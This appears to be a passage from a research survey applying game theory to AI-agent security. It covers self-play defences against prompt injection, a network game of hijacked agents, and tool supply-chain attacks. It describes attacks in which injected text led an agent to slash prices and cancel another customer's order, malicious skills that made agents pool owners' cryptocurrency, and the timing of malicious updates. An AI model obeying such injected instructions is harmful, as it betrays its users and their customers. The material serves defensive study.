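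| Defender | Attacks that succeed | Attacked tasks completed safely | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% | 75.6% |
| Self-play without older opponents | 28.1% | 52.9% | 80.0% |
| Self-play with older opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% | 79.2% |
| All three stages | 0.2% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

The untrained agent completed 39.6% of the attacked tasks safely. It completed another 21.5% unsafely, and in those cases the user would have seen a finished task and might not have noticed the attack.

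Most of the improvement came from the last stage, in which the defender copies stronger models. Self-play alone did only about five percentage points better than training on fixed attacks, and older opponents accounted for about two of those points. But self-play also made the last stage more effective. When Zhang and colleagues skipped self-play and had the defender copy the same stronger models under fixed attacks, 15.0% of attacks still succeeded. Using the self-play attackers to generate the examples lowered this to 6.0%, and starting from the self-play defender as well lowered it to 0.25%.

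The average for ordinary tasks doesn't show the large changes in both directions. In a separate test, the share of banking tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 94% to 69%, while the share of shopping tasks rose from 35% to 60%. There were only 16 banking tasks and 20 shopping tasks, so some of the change may be chance.

### Self-play at OpenAI's scale

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment at OpenAI. Starting from GPT-5.5, OpenAI trained an attacker model, also called GPT-Red, with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI calls this the largest published safety training run.

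GPT-Red can send draft injections to the defender and use the responses to revise them before submitting a final version, whereas CoER's attacker gets one try at each place and learns only from what the defender did earlier in the same task. In game-theoretic terms, GPT-Red is a follower that learns the leader's strategy by sampling it, like the developer who submits throwaway tools to learn a registry's inspection policy. A separate check rejects attacks that change anything a real attacker couldn't control.

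Before the main run, Wallace and colleagues studied self-play in smaller experiments on direct prompt injection, where the attack arrives in a message to the model rather than in a tool's output. The attacker's success rate rose each time the attacker found a new trick and fell as the defender learned to resist it.

This pattern could mean that the models are improving or that they are cycling through the same strategies. Wallace and colleagues tested attackers from each stage of training against defenders from all the other stages. Later attackers were nearly always better than earlier ones against all the defenders, including early ones. If the models had only been cycling, some later attackers would have lost their advantage against earlier defenders. Defenders trained through self-play also became more robust than those trained against a frozen attacker.

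An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker nine different frozen defenders, it found attacks that worked on particular models but not always on the others. GPT-Red therefore trained against a range of models, up to and including GPT-5.5.

GPT-Red also did well outside its training environments. It attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 public competition on indirect prompt injection and succeeded more often than the human competitors had. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

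OpenAI then used attacks generated by GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and tested the result:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacks it in the competition's scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attacks succeed |
| Replay of human attacks from the competition | None succeed, after correction of one grading error |
| Strongest GPT-Red attacks, and types of task left out of training | Model resists between just over 50% and 89% |
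| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Model resists 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The third row is deliberately hard, because GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and was tested on the stronger half. Some of the failures there may be grading errors. OpenAI alone measured all these figures, on its own models and mostly with its own attacks. People outside OpenAI wrote the human attacks, but they did so before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adapt to it.

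### Is a defender that resists its training partner near equilibrium?

If a trained attacker succeeds against a defender 1% of the time, the best possible attacker succeeds at least that often, and perhaps much more. The 1% is therefore only a lower limit on the best attacker's success rate, and showing that the defender is near equilibrium requires an upper limit.

To measure the gap, researchers have to freeze the defender and find a new best response to it. (The next section defines this measure, called exploitability.) With a language model, they cannot be sure they have found the best attack, so in practice a new attacker gives only a lower bound on the gap. But it can show that a defender is far from equilibrium, which the attacker it trained against may be unable to do.

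A fresh attacker can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), a study of another defence against injection, tried to train an attacker against its own models. In most cases the attacker never earned a reward, which the study does not treat as evidence of robustness. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. An attacker that makes 2,000 attempts then has an 82% chance of never succeeding, in which case it learns nothing. An attacker that makes a million attempts would succeed about 100 times and could build on those successes.

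CoER's final defender has faced several kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Attacker from self-play, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Four saved attackers, two attempts each | 5.0% |
| Self-play attacker, trained further against the frozen defender | At most 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4, with new attack goals and one chance to revise | 14.1% |

The third row looks most like a best response, but that attacker had trained alongside earlier versions of the defender and shared its base model, so it may have had the same blind spots. GPT-5.4 had no such history. The imitation stage cut the co-trained attacker's success rate from 25.8% to 0.2%, but GPT-5.4's only from 15.8% to 14.1%. The two tests used different goals and procedures, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the gain from imitation applies only to attackers like those used in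 training.

OpenAI's experiments point to a similar problem. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained without an improving defender did better mainly against the model they had trained on, and worse against others. The researchers wanted an attacker that works on any model, but measuring one defender's distance from equilibrium requires an attacker specialised against that defender. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 but had trained on earlier models, so an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might well succeed more than 4% of the time.

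Researchers have tested some self-play defenders that other teams built. When Wen and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam, the AutoDAN-turbo attack still succeeded 66.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tested MAGIC against injections through tool outputs, which it was not designed to resist. Attacks succeeded 18.6% of the time, but the model completed only 25.5% of ordinary tasks, so some attacks may have failed because the model struggled to carry out any instructions, including the attacker's.

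There is also some outside evidence on OpenAI's models, which have been trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 12.6% against GPT-5.4. That fits OpenAI's account, but the rate for the older and smaller GPT-5-Nano was only 8.4%, so self-play may not explain the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. *INFUSE* also compares 19 models rather than searching for the best attack on one of them.

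How hard the attacker searches can change the result considerably. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compared two automated attacks on the same 80 scenarios. An existing attack succeeded in two scenarios, and giving it more turns didn't seem to help. A new attack that adapts to the defender succeeded in six, with a budget of 25 queries. Attacks were also stronger when the attacker could read the defender's reasoning, which CoER's attacker can't do.

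Few criminals could afford to train something like GPT-Red, but 25 queries cost very little.

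## How is an equilibrium computed for a whole network of agents?

Self-play trains one attacker against one defender. But a company may run dozens of agents that pass work to one another, and an attacker who hijacks one may reach the others. The defender therefore has to decide which agents to watch. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) models this contest as the Agentic Network Security Game (ANSG) and proposes a way to find its equilibrium that requires less computation.

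### Players and moves in the network game

Suppose a research agent reads web pages and sends summaries to a writing agent, which drafts emails for a third agent to send. In ANSG, each agent is a node in a network, and links show which agents receive its output. The agents carry out workloads, which are tasks of some value to the defender. Each node is either benign or malicious. A malicious agent pursues the attacker's goals, possibly while still doing its normal job, and can plant instructions in its output that infect the agents downstream. In the example, text on a web page could control the outgoing email, even though the sending agent never reads the page.

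The attacker can inject or probe. To inject, the attacker picks an agent, a goal and one of two channels:

- Indirect prompt injection adds the attacker's goal to a workload. The workload still completes normally, so the defender has only a faint trace to go on.
- Malicious tool triggering redirects a tool call that the agent was already making. This does more damage, but the proper output goes missing and the defender is more likely to notice.

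The attacker can't see when the defender resets an agent, so it probes to learn which hijacked agents are probably still malicious.

The defender can audit, reprompt, reset or isolate an agent. An audit gives a noisy signal of whether the agent is malicious, and more valuable attacker goals are easier to detect. Reprompting is a mild intervention. A reset makes the agent benign again but erases the context it has built up, which lowers the defender's payoff. Isolation cuts the agent's links to the others, which stops an infection from spreading.

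The attacker gains the value of the goals that hijacked agents carry out, and the defender loses the value of the workloads those agents corrupt. Each player has its own values, so the gain and loss need not be equal, which makes the game general-sum. Each player chooses a policy, a rule for picking moves based on what it has seen so far, without seeing the other's policy. The solution is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the defender gets no benefit from committing to a policy first.

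### Why the payoffs have to be simulated

Every payoff in the inspection game can be calculated with a little arithmetic, but a network of 20 agents has about a million combinations of benign and malicious nodes, even before counting what each player has observed. Infections spread by chance, audits can give wrong results, and both players' later moves depend on these events. Since there is no practical formula for the average result, Lanier and colleagues run the game repeatedly with the same two policies and average each player's payoffs.

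These averages are imprecise. In the paper's synthetic test games, a single run's result typically differs from the true average by 10% of the payoff range. Averaging four runs reduces the typical error to 5%, and averaging 16 reduces it to 2.5%.

ANSG extends a simulator for ordinary computer networks introduced in *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025). *CyGym* used the simulator to study a network under an attack modelled on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign against US infrastructure. The table shows the results when the attacker used its computed equilibrium policy against three defences.

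| Defence | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy | 1,328 | −14.7 |
| No defence | 1,274 | −38.4 |
| Scan every 7 days, full reset every 30 | 840 | −442.2 |

The fixed schedule lowered the attacker's payoff the most, but it left the defender much worse off than having no defence, probably because resets discard finished work and delay new work. The equilibrium policy was best for the defender, even though the attacker earned slightly more than against no defence. Anyone comparing the three defences only by the attacker's payoff would have chosen the fixed schedule, which was the worst for the defender.

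### Growing a small game into a large one

Nobody can list every policy for a network, so Lanier and colleagues use policy-space response oracles (PSRO). This method starts with a few policies for each side and repeats three steps:

1. Simulate every pair of attacker and defender policies to fill in a small payoff table.
2. Solve the table for a mixed equilibrium.
3. For each side, train a best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture and add it to the table.

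The process stops when neither side's new policy does better than its current mixture. The inspection game with d = 0.9 is small enough to work through by hand, starting from a registry that never inspects and a developer who stays honest.

| Round | Registry's policies | Developer's policies | Equilibrium of the small game | Policy to add | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never inspect | Honest | Never inspect, honest | Attack | $90 |
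| 2 | Never inspect | Honest, attack | Never inspect, always attack | Inspect | $175 |
| 3 | Never inspect, inspect | Honest, attack | Inspect 67%, attack 2.8% | None | $0 |

In round 1, the developer can earn $90 by attacking a registry that never inspects. In round 2, the registry loses $200 on every attack and could cut the loss to $25 by inspecting. In round 3, the table contains the whole game, so its solution is the mixed equilibrium derived earlier.

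The last column shows exploitability, the most that either player could gain by changing only its own strategy. It is zero at an exact equilibrium. Exploitability rose from $90 to $175 before falling to zero, so stopping PSRO early can leave the players further from equilibrium than they were in a previous round.

PSRO's result also depends on how good the training in step 3 is. If training had missed "attack" in round 1, the process would have stopped there, and exploitability would have appeared to be zero when it was actually $90. PSRO generalises an older method called double oracle. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) explain in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* that double oracle reaches an equilibrium of the full game if every best response is exact, but that computing an exact one for a large network is intractable. They use reinforcement learning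 to find approximate best responses, and save time by considering only a small set of promising devices at each step.

The best-response search in the CyGym study picks a promising action for each device separately and then merges these actions. It can therefore miss an attack that benefits the attacker only when it hits two devices together, as Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge. Attacks on agents can have this form, as the calendar attack in the first section did.

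### Simulating only the payoffs that matter

Filling in the table is the expensive part. With six policies on each side it has 36 pairs, and adding one policy to each side creates 13 more. Each pair needs many runs of the simulator, whereas solving the table takes milliseconds. Lanier and colleagues therefore propose regret-weighted payoff sampling (RWPS), where a player's regret is the most that player could gain by switching strategy. RWPS works as follows:

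1. Fit a model to all the payoffs measured so far, and use it to predict the missing ones and estimate how uncertain each prediction is.
2. Generate many versions of the table that fit these predictions, and solve each one to estimate how much weight each policy has at equilibrium.
3. Score each missing pair by multiplying the two policies' weights by the uncertainty of the prediction, and simulate the pair with the highest score.
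4. In 15% of cases, simulate a random pair instead.

The random choices guard against errors in the prediction model, which can give the same prediction for two policies with very different payoffs. A method that always followed the model might never simulate the policy that matters.

RWPS deliberately leaves some payoffs inaccurate, which makes the usual error bound uninformative. That bound says that an equilibrium computed from an estimated table leaves each player with a regret of at most twice the largest error anywhere in the table. Lanier and colleagues prove a bound in which an error counts only as much as the opponent uses the policy concerned:

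regret ≤ 2 × max over i of Σⱼ wⱼ × |errorᵢⱼ|

Here wⱼ is the probability that the opponent plays policy j, and errorᵢⱼ is the error in the player's own payoff when it plays policy i against j. Any inaccuracy in solving the table adds to the regret. If the opponent never plays policy j, errors in column j add nothing to it.

Suppose the registry believes it loses $25 on average when it inspects a malicious tool, but it actually loses $61 because cleaning up takes longer than expected. The error is $36, but only one submission in 36 is malicious at the computed equilibrium, so the weighted error is $1. The new bound on the registry's regret is $2, compared with $72 under the old one. The actual regret is 67 cents. The paper also gives a sharper bound that counts only harmful errors, those that make an alternative look worse than it is or a policy in use look better than it is. In this example,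 the sharper bound is exactly 67 cents.

The theory also shows that regret depends only on the payoffs from pairing any policy of one side with a policy the other side uses at equilibrium. With 21 policies per side, that is 80 of the 441 pairs if each side uses two policies at equilibrium, but 360 if each uses 12, which leaves few pairs that can be skipped.

In 240 test runs, the tighter bound averaged a quarter of the old one. But both bounds depend on the true errors, which an analyst can know only by simulating the payoffs accurately. In their conclusion, Lanier and colleagues claim that the tighter bounds need no access to the true payoffs. This contradicts their analysis, where they describe these bounds as diagnostics that can't serve as certificates.

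They do offer a separate certificate that uses only simulated payoffs and assumes the highest possible payoff wherever data are missing, but it is very loose. In two synthetic games, it guaranteed only that exploitability was below about 94% of the payoff range, when the true figures were about 2% and 4%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 32,640 runs, about 18 times as many as simulating every pair in the table four times.

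### Results on the network game

For the ANSG test, Lanier and colleagues used a table with seven policies on each side. Every method started with the payoffs for the first six policies on each side and could simulate some of the remaining 13 payoffs. The researchers also simulated the whole table to calculate each result's exploitability within it. The figures below are averages over 16 repetitions, in the simulator's own payoff units.

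| Method | 1 payoff bought | 2 bought | 3 bought | 4 bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | Lowest level | Lowest level | Lowest level | Lowest level |
| RWPS with random choice of pairs | 21,100 | 18,800 | 15,700 | Lowest level |
| Progressive sampling | 197,000 | 197,000 | 197,000 | 197,000 |

RWPS reached the lowest level with one new payoff, while the version that chose pairs at random needed four. Plain random sampling and an older search method needed most of the 13. Progressive sampling, which drops pairs once it has enough evidence that they don't matter, needs so many runs per pair that these budgets were too small for it to evaluate any.

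The result is encouraging but narrow. All 16 repetitions used the same pool of policies, and one payoff was enough, which suggests that few of the missing ones could affect this equilibrium. Lanier and colleagues also used a simpler model in place of the neural network that normally predicts missing payoffs, because the network did worse than a flat average on this table. They knew this only because they had simulated the missing payoffs, which a user trying to save simulations would not have done.

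The ANSG test also covers only one expansion of the table. The paper's evidence from full PSRO runs comes from synthetic games. Over 12 rounds, RWPS used 256 simulator runs to fill in payoffs, compared with 784 when every payoff was simulated. In one game, its final exploitability was 2.4% of the payoff range, compared with 3.6% for full simulation, a difference that could be due to chance. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide soldiers among battlefields, RWPS's final exploitability was 8.2%, compared with 4.5% for full simulation and 29.3% for random sampling. On another cyber-defence simulator, Cyberwheel, RWPS had no clear advantage over simpler methods.

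### What the equilibrium tells a defender

In an equilibrium computed this way, no policy in the searched set would do better against the opponent's mixture in the simulator. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) makes explicit that regret is relative to the set of alternative policies considered. A defender's mixture that holds up against seven attacker policies could still lose to an eighth. CoER's final defender, discussed in the previous section, had the same weakness against an attacker it hadn't trained with.

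The equilibrium also depends on the rates built into the simulator, including how often injections succeed, how reliable audits are and how easily infections spread. Lanier and colleagues describe how some of these rates relate, for instance that tool triggering is easier to detect than prompt injection. But they publish no numerical values for the rates and cite no measurements of real agents to support them.

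At least one of the assumptions doesn't fit all the evidence. In ANSG, a tool whose malicious behaviour is triggered doesn't produce its legitimate output, which helps reveal the attack. But the Trojan tools that Hu and colleagues ran still did their advertised job, so a defender who relied on missing output as a warning would overlook tools like these.

The CyGym study shows how much such choices can matter. The software flaws it models come from the US National Vulnerability Database, but Lanier and Vorobeychik set the rewards themselves: 1 for an ordinary compromise, 10 for one made through a domain controller (a server that manages access to the network), and −0.5 for a scan. Because they also assumed that 40% of the machines were compromised at the start, an attacker who did nothing still earned 971 against the equilibrium defence, almost three-quarters of what the equilibrium attacker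 earned. The defender scanned less when they raised the value of uninterrupted work or the penalty for defending, and it stopped defending altogether when that penalty was very high.

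## Why do supply-chain attacks need more than two players?

The network game in the previous section has one defender, who owns every agent, pays for every audit and bears every loss. A tool supply chain divides these roles. A developer writes the tool, a registry distributes it, a company installs it, and the tool may steal data from the company's customers. In two attacks from 2025 and 2026, the organisations best placed to stop the attack had little to lose from it.

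### An email tool that copied its users' mail

In September 2025, a developer published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. The package let AI agents send email through the delivery service Postmark, and the developer had copied its code from Postmark's own MCP server. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, dates the first upload to 15 September (*Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, 2025). The first fifteen versions did only what the developer advertised. The sixteenth, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, also sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer.

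Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The developer had already deleted the package by then, so the malicious version was on npm for at most about eight days. OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, published a public warning, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September. But deleting a package from npm doesn't remove it from users' machines, where it could go on copying email until somebody uninstalled it.

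Nobody knows how many people it affected. Koi, which sells protection against such attacks, guessed 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that a fifth were in use. Paubox, an email security company, gives a total of 1,643 downloads.

Several parties could have prevented the attack. Npm could have examined the update before distributing it. Postmark says it had not published its server on npm before the incident, which left the name free for an impostor. The companies that installed the package could have stayed on a version they had reviewed. But the stolen mail included things like invoices and password resets, and many of the people it was addressed to had probably never heard of the package.

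### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The second attack was much larger. It took place on ClawHub, the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 seemed to come from a single campaign. By 16 February 2026, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count had risen to 824. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that another security team traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Publishing required only a skill file and an account more than a week old. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings.

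The users who installed these skills lost passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, while the marketplace lost none of these. Bad publicity nevertheless led it to act. OpenClaw announced that it would scan every skill at publication and every day afterwards, block those classed as malicious, and leave suspicious ones available with a warning. It also told users that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe, and that they should review the permissions a skill requests.

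Scanning didn't stop every malicious skill. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. Another company had publicly disclosed one of them in March, and it was still available in mid-May. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

Most malicious skills do seem to be removed eventually. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, confirmed 627 malicious skills in an April 2026 snapshot of 66,157. By 15 July, they could still identify only 23 of the 627 in the registry. Some of the others may have come back, since *Technical Report* (2026), a study of ClawHub and a second marketplace, found that attackers republish the same skill under new names and accounts.

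One of Unit 42's five cases was a skill designed to take money from people who never installed it. The skill got agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency so that the operator could buy a new token cheaply before its public launch. Outside buyers might then mistake the agents' activity for real demand and buy the operator's tokens at a higher price. In a two-player game between the developer and either the registry or the user, the defender's payoff would not include those buyers' losses.

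### Who can act and who loses

The two incidents divide the ability to act and the losses in similar ways:

| Party | What it could do | What it stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Check tools and updates, verify publishers | Reputation, time spent cleaning up |
| Company whose name the attacker copied | Publish an official tool first, watch for impostors | Reputation |
| User who installs the tool | Review it, limit its access, delay updates | Passwords, files, money, customers' trust |
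| The user's customers | Almost nothing | Private correspondence, access to their accounts |

Suppose a malicious tool has a 20% chance of reaching a company. If it did, it would cause $1,000 in losses, with the registry losing $20, the company $180 and the company's customers $800. A $30 check would halve the risk, saving $100 on average. But the registry would save only $2 and the company $18, so neither buys the check. The customers would save $80 but cannot run it.

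A two-player model that assigns the combined $1,000 loss to "the defender" predicts that the defender will buy the check. The prediction becomes correct if the company must compensate its customers in full, because the check then saves the company $98.

### When one firm's protection depends on another's

Defenders can also put one another at risk. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) study this in *Interdependent Security*, using the example of airlines that transfer luggage to one another. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag from an airline that doesn't screen. The same structure fits two companies whose agents exchange messages and files, since a malicious tool at one company can reach the other through those exchanges.

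Suppose a successful attack costs a company 1,000. An unprotected company has a 20% chance of suffering one directly, and a 30% chance of passing one on to the other company. Protection costs 170. It stops direct attacks, and so also stops the company from passing them on, but it does nothing about attacks that arrive from the other company. The average costs are:

| | Second company protects | Second company doesn't protect |
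|---|---|---|
| First company protects | 170 each | First: 470; second: 200 |
| First company doesn't protect | First: 200; second: 470 | 440 each |

The 470 is the cost of protection plus 30% of 1,000. The 440 is the direct loss of 200 plus only 80% of 300, because in the model a second attack does no further damage to a company that has already suffered one.

If the other company protects, protecting costs 170 and not protecting costs 200, so it's better to protect. If the other company doesn't, protecting costs 470 and not protecting costs 440, so it's better not to. There are therefore two equilibria in which neither company randomises. Both protect and pay 170 each, or neither does and they lose 440 each. In general this happens when

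direct loss × (1 − chance of spread) < cost of protection < direct loss

which here is 140 < 170 < 200. Protection is worth only 140 next to an unprotected neighbour because 30% of the time the company would suffer the loss anyway.

The problem is trust more than cost. With these numbers, a company should protect if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will. A subsidy of slightly more than 30 to one company would make protection its best choice whatever the other did. The other would then protect without a subsidy, and each company's costs would fall by 270 or more. Kunreuther and Heal suggest regulation, taxes or coordination through an industry association. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) instead studies groups that agree on protection, which it notes often happens in practice.

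The number of companies also matters. In the airline model, extra airlines don't increase the total risk because a dangerous bag can go to only one other airline, but malicious code can copy itself to every company. If each unprotected company separately had a 30% chance of infecting any other, protection would be worth 200 × 0.7 = 140 with one unprotected neighbour, 34 with five and less than 6 with ten. Kunreuther and Heal make the same point about computer networks, where the incentive to protect approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

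The result also depends on the assumption that protection can't stop attacks from a neighbour. *Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) adds a parameter for the share of such attacks that still get through. In the example, protecting next to an unprotected neighbour costs 170 plus 300 times that share, which is less than 440 if the share is below 90%. Protection that stopped just over a tenth of attacks from a neighbour would remove the bad equilibrium. Restricting what an agent can do with text from outside could plausibly stop that many, but scanning a company's own tools would not.

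### A registry next to a company

*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to players who differ, as companies and registries do. Suppose the first player in the example is a registry that loses only 100 from an attack, while the second is still a company that loses 1,000. The registry's direct loss averages 20, so it never pays 170 for protection. The company knows this, so it doesn't pay for protection either and loses 440 on average. The good equilibrium, in which both protect, no longer exists, even though the company's own costs and risks haven't changed.

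The company could pay the registry to protect. Without an agreement, the registry loses 44 on average and the company's cost is 440. If both protect, each has a cost of 170, so any payment from the company between 126 and 270 would leave both better off. But a real registry has thousands of users, and each would prefer the others to pay.

### An attacker who chooses the weaker firm

Kunreuther and Heal treat the chance of an attack as fixed, like the chance of a fire. Real attackers choose their targets, so Chan and colleagues add an attacker who picks at most one target at a time and gains whatever the defenders lose, minus the cost of the attack.

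With only one attack and the same numbers as before, the outcome changes: in equilibrium neither company protects itself, and the attacker can choose either. Protection saves a company 200 if the attacker targets it and nothing otherwise, so paying 170 for it is worthwhile only if the company is at least 85% likely to be the target. The attacker can't be that likely to target both. If only one company protected itself, the attacker would target the other, and the first company's protection would be wasted.

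This result depends on the order of moves. In *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), the attacker sees all the defences before choosing a target. If the two companies face such an attacker, mutual protection is an equilibrium again, because a company that dropped its protection would certainly be attacked and would lose 200 to save 170. It is still also an equilibrium for neither company to protect itself, because a company that protected itself alone would pay 170 and still be attacked through its neighbour. A defence can deter an attacker only if the attacker can see it, as with a registry's public inspection policy.

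The model allows only one attack at a time partly to keep the calculation manageable, since the number of possible combinations of targets grows exponentially with the number of companies. This limit is realistic for an attacker who needs months to prepare, but not for the ClawHub attackers, who published hundreds of skills at once. If attacks require no resources, the attacker might as well try every company every time, and the risk each company faces is fixed again, as Kunreuther and Heal assumed.

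### When to spring a rug pull

The developer of postmark-mcp also had to decide when to turn it malicious. A developer who does this early reaches few users, but one who waits may lose the chance, for example if the registry removes the impostor or users move to a rival tool.

A simple calculation illustrates the choice. Let h be the rate per day at which the developer risks losing the opportunity, so that the chance of still having it after t days is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. The expected number of users that the attack reaches is then

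installations on day t × e^(−ht)

Waiting pays as long as installations grow by a larger percentage per day than h. If a tool gains 100 users every day, its growth rate is 100% after one day, 10% after ten days and 2% after fifty. The best day to attack is the day on which this rate has fallen to h:

| Risk of losing the opportunity (h) | Best day to attack | Installations by then | Expected users reached |
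|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a day | 50 | 5,000 | 1,839 |
| 10% a day | 10 | 1,000 | 368 |
| 50% a day | 2 | 200 | 74 |

Doubling the risk, h, halves the number of users the attacker expects to reach. But a code scanner can't raise h, because the code contains nothing malicious until the update. Postmark could have raised it by looking for packages that used its name, and npm by checking who published them.

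Faster removal after the attack, by contrast, doesn't change the best day to attack, because it reduces what the attacker earns from each user by the same proportion whichever day the attacker chooses. It can still make the whole plan unprofitable. The calculation leaves out people who install the tool after it turns malicious, and any honest income that would give the developer a reason to wait longer.

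A two-day wait is consistent with a developer who expected to lose the opportunity quickly or was just impatient. Koi describes a tool that developers relied on every day and warns that such a tool can stay harmless for months, but ThaiCERT's dates don't support that picture of this package. Someone who sees only the version number may mistake fifteen versions in two days for a long history. A registry could easily prevent this by displaying the package's age next to the version number.

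### Waiting before an update

Users can respond by delaying updates, hoping somebody else discovers a malicious one first. How well this works depends on how many others do the same.

Suppose scanners find a malicious update at a rate of 0.1 a day, and users who install it immediately find it at a rate of 0.4 a day if almost everyone updates at once. If a share w of users waits seven days, fewer people are testing the update, and the chance that it survives the wait is

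e^(−7 × (0.1 + 0.4 × (1 − w)))

| Share of users who wait | Chance that the update survives seven days | Share of all users who install it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 12% | 56% |
| 80% | 28% | 43% |
| 90% | 38% | 44% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

The rates are invented, but the pattern is general. A user who waits while few others do is almost safe, but if everyone waits, only the scanners check updates, and half the malicious ones go undetected.

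In the interdependent security game, a company that protects itself also protects its neighbour, but here a user who waits makes waiting less effective for everyone else. In this example, users as a group do best when about 82% of them wait, but each individual is safer waiting whatever the others do. If users cared only about avoiding the malicious update, they would all wait, and more of them would install it than if some had gone first. In practice, some users update early because they want new features or security fixes. A registry could also spread the risk by releasing each update to a small random group first, or by giving users different delays.

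*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how many projects wait before updating. Dependabot is a GitHub service that proposes updates to the outside software a project uses. In July 2025, GitHub added a "cooldown" setting that makes Dependabot wait a given number of days before proposing a new version. The study started from the 10,000 most popular projects on GitHub and identified 1,462 that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. By the end of April 2026, 135 of these (9.2%) had adopted a cooldown.

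Most adopters use a seven-day delay. Projects configure Dependabot separately for each type of software package, and the adopters had 251 such configurations with a cooldown. Of these, 97.2% set one general delay, and 64.3% of those set it to seven days. Security was at least part of the reason in 83 of the 92 adoptions whose reason the researchers could identify. Many of these projects were responding to an automatic warning from a security checker. Adoption rose fastest in March and April 2026, and no project gave up cooldowns entirely. The rise came around the time that attackers published malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package, but the study doesn't establish that the attack caused it.

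If 9.2% of users waited, the formula would give a malicious update about a 4% chance of surviving the week, so those users would get almost the full benefit of waiting. More package managers are offering the setting, and the benefit could shrink if a seven-day delay became the default. Tanaka and colleagues measured who uses cooldowns, not whether cooldowns stop attacks, and projects that use Dependabot may not be typical of people who install tools for agents.

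The postmark-mcp attack suggests that seven days may be too short. A user who waited that long could have installed the malicious version on 24 September, the day before Koi's report, unless the developer had already deleted it. An attacker who knows that seven days is the usual delay can also keep the malicious code inactive for eight days. Early users would then have nothing to notice, and the discovery rate would fall towards that of the scanners. But longer delays leave known security flaws unrepaired for longer, unless the user makes an exception for urgent fixes.

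### What signatures take away from the attacker

Another defence lets companies check where a tool came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) describes a system in which the publisher digitally signs a package when preparing it, and the registry adds its own signature when accepting it. A company then specifies which registry may supply packages under which names, and its software rejects any package that lacks the right registry's signature.

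The system targets dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package in a public registry with the same name as one in a company's private registry but a higher version number. The company's software may then choose the attacker's package because it appears newer. Existing defences rely on settings that fail without warning if they are misconfigured. With McCann's system, the company's software would reject the attacker's package because it would lack the private registry's signature.

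In game terms, signatures remove some of the attacker's options and leave others:

| Attacker's option | Do the two signatures stop it? |
|---|---|
| Copy the name of a private package in a public registry | Yes |
| Imitate a trusted registry | Yes |
| Publish under a name that resembles a trusted one | No |
| Build up a tool honestly, then turn it malicious | No |
| Steal a trusted publisher's signing key | No |

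McCann places look-alike names outside the system's scope, and the analysis assumes that attackers can't obtain private keys or get inside the company's registry.

How much blocking one attack helps depends on the attacker's next-best option. Suppose copying a private name would earn an attacker $60 after costs, a look-alike name $40 and a stolen key $30. Blocking the first option reduces the attacker's gain only to $40. If signatures also lead users to trust signed tools more and check them less, a stolen key might earn $50, and the attacker would then steal keys.

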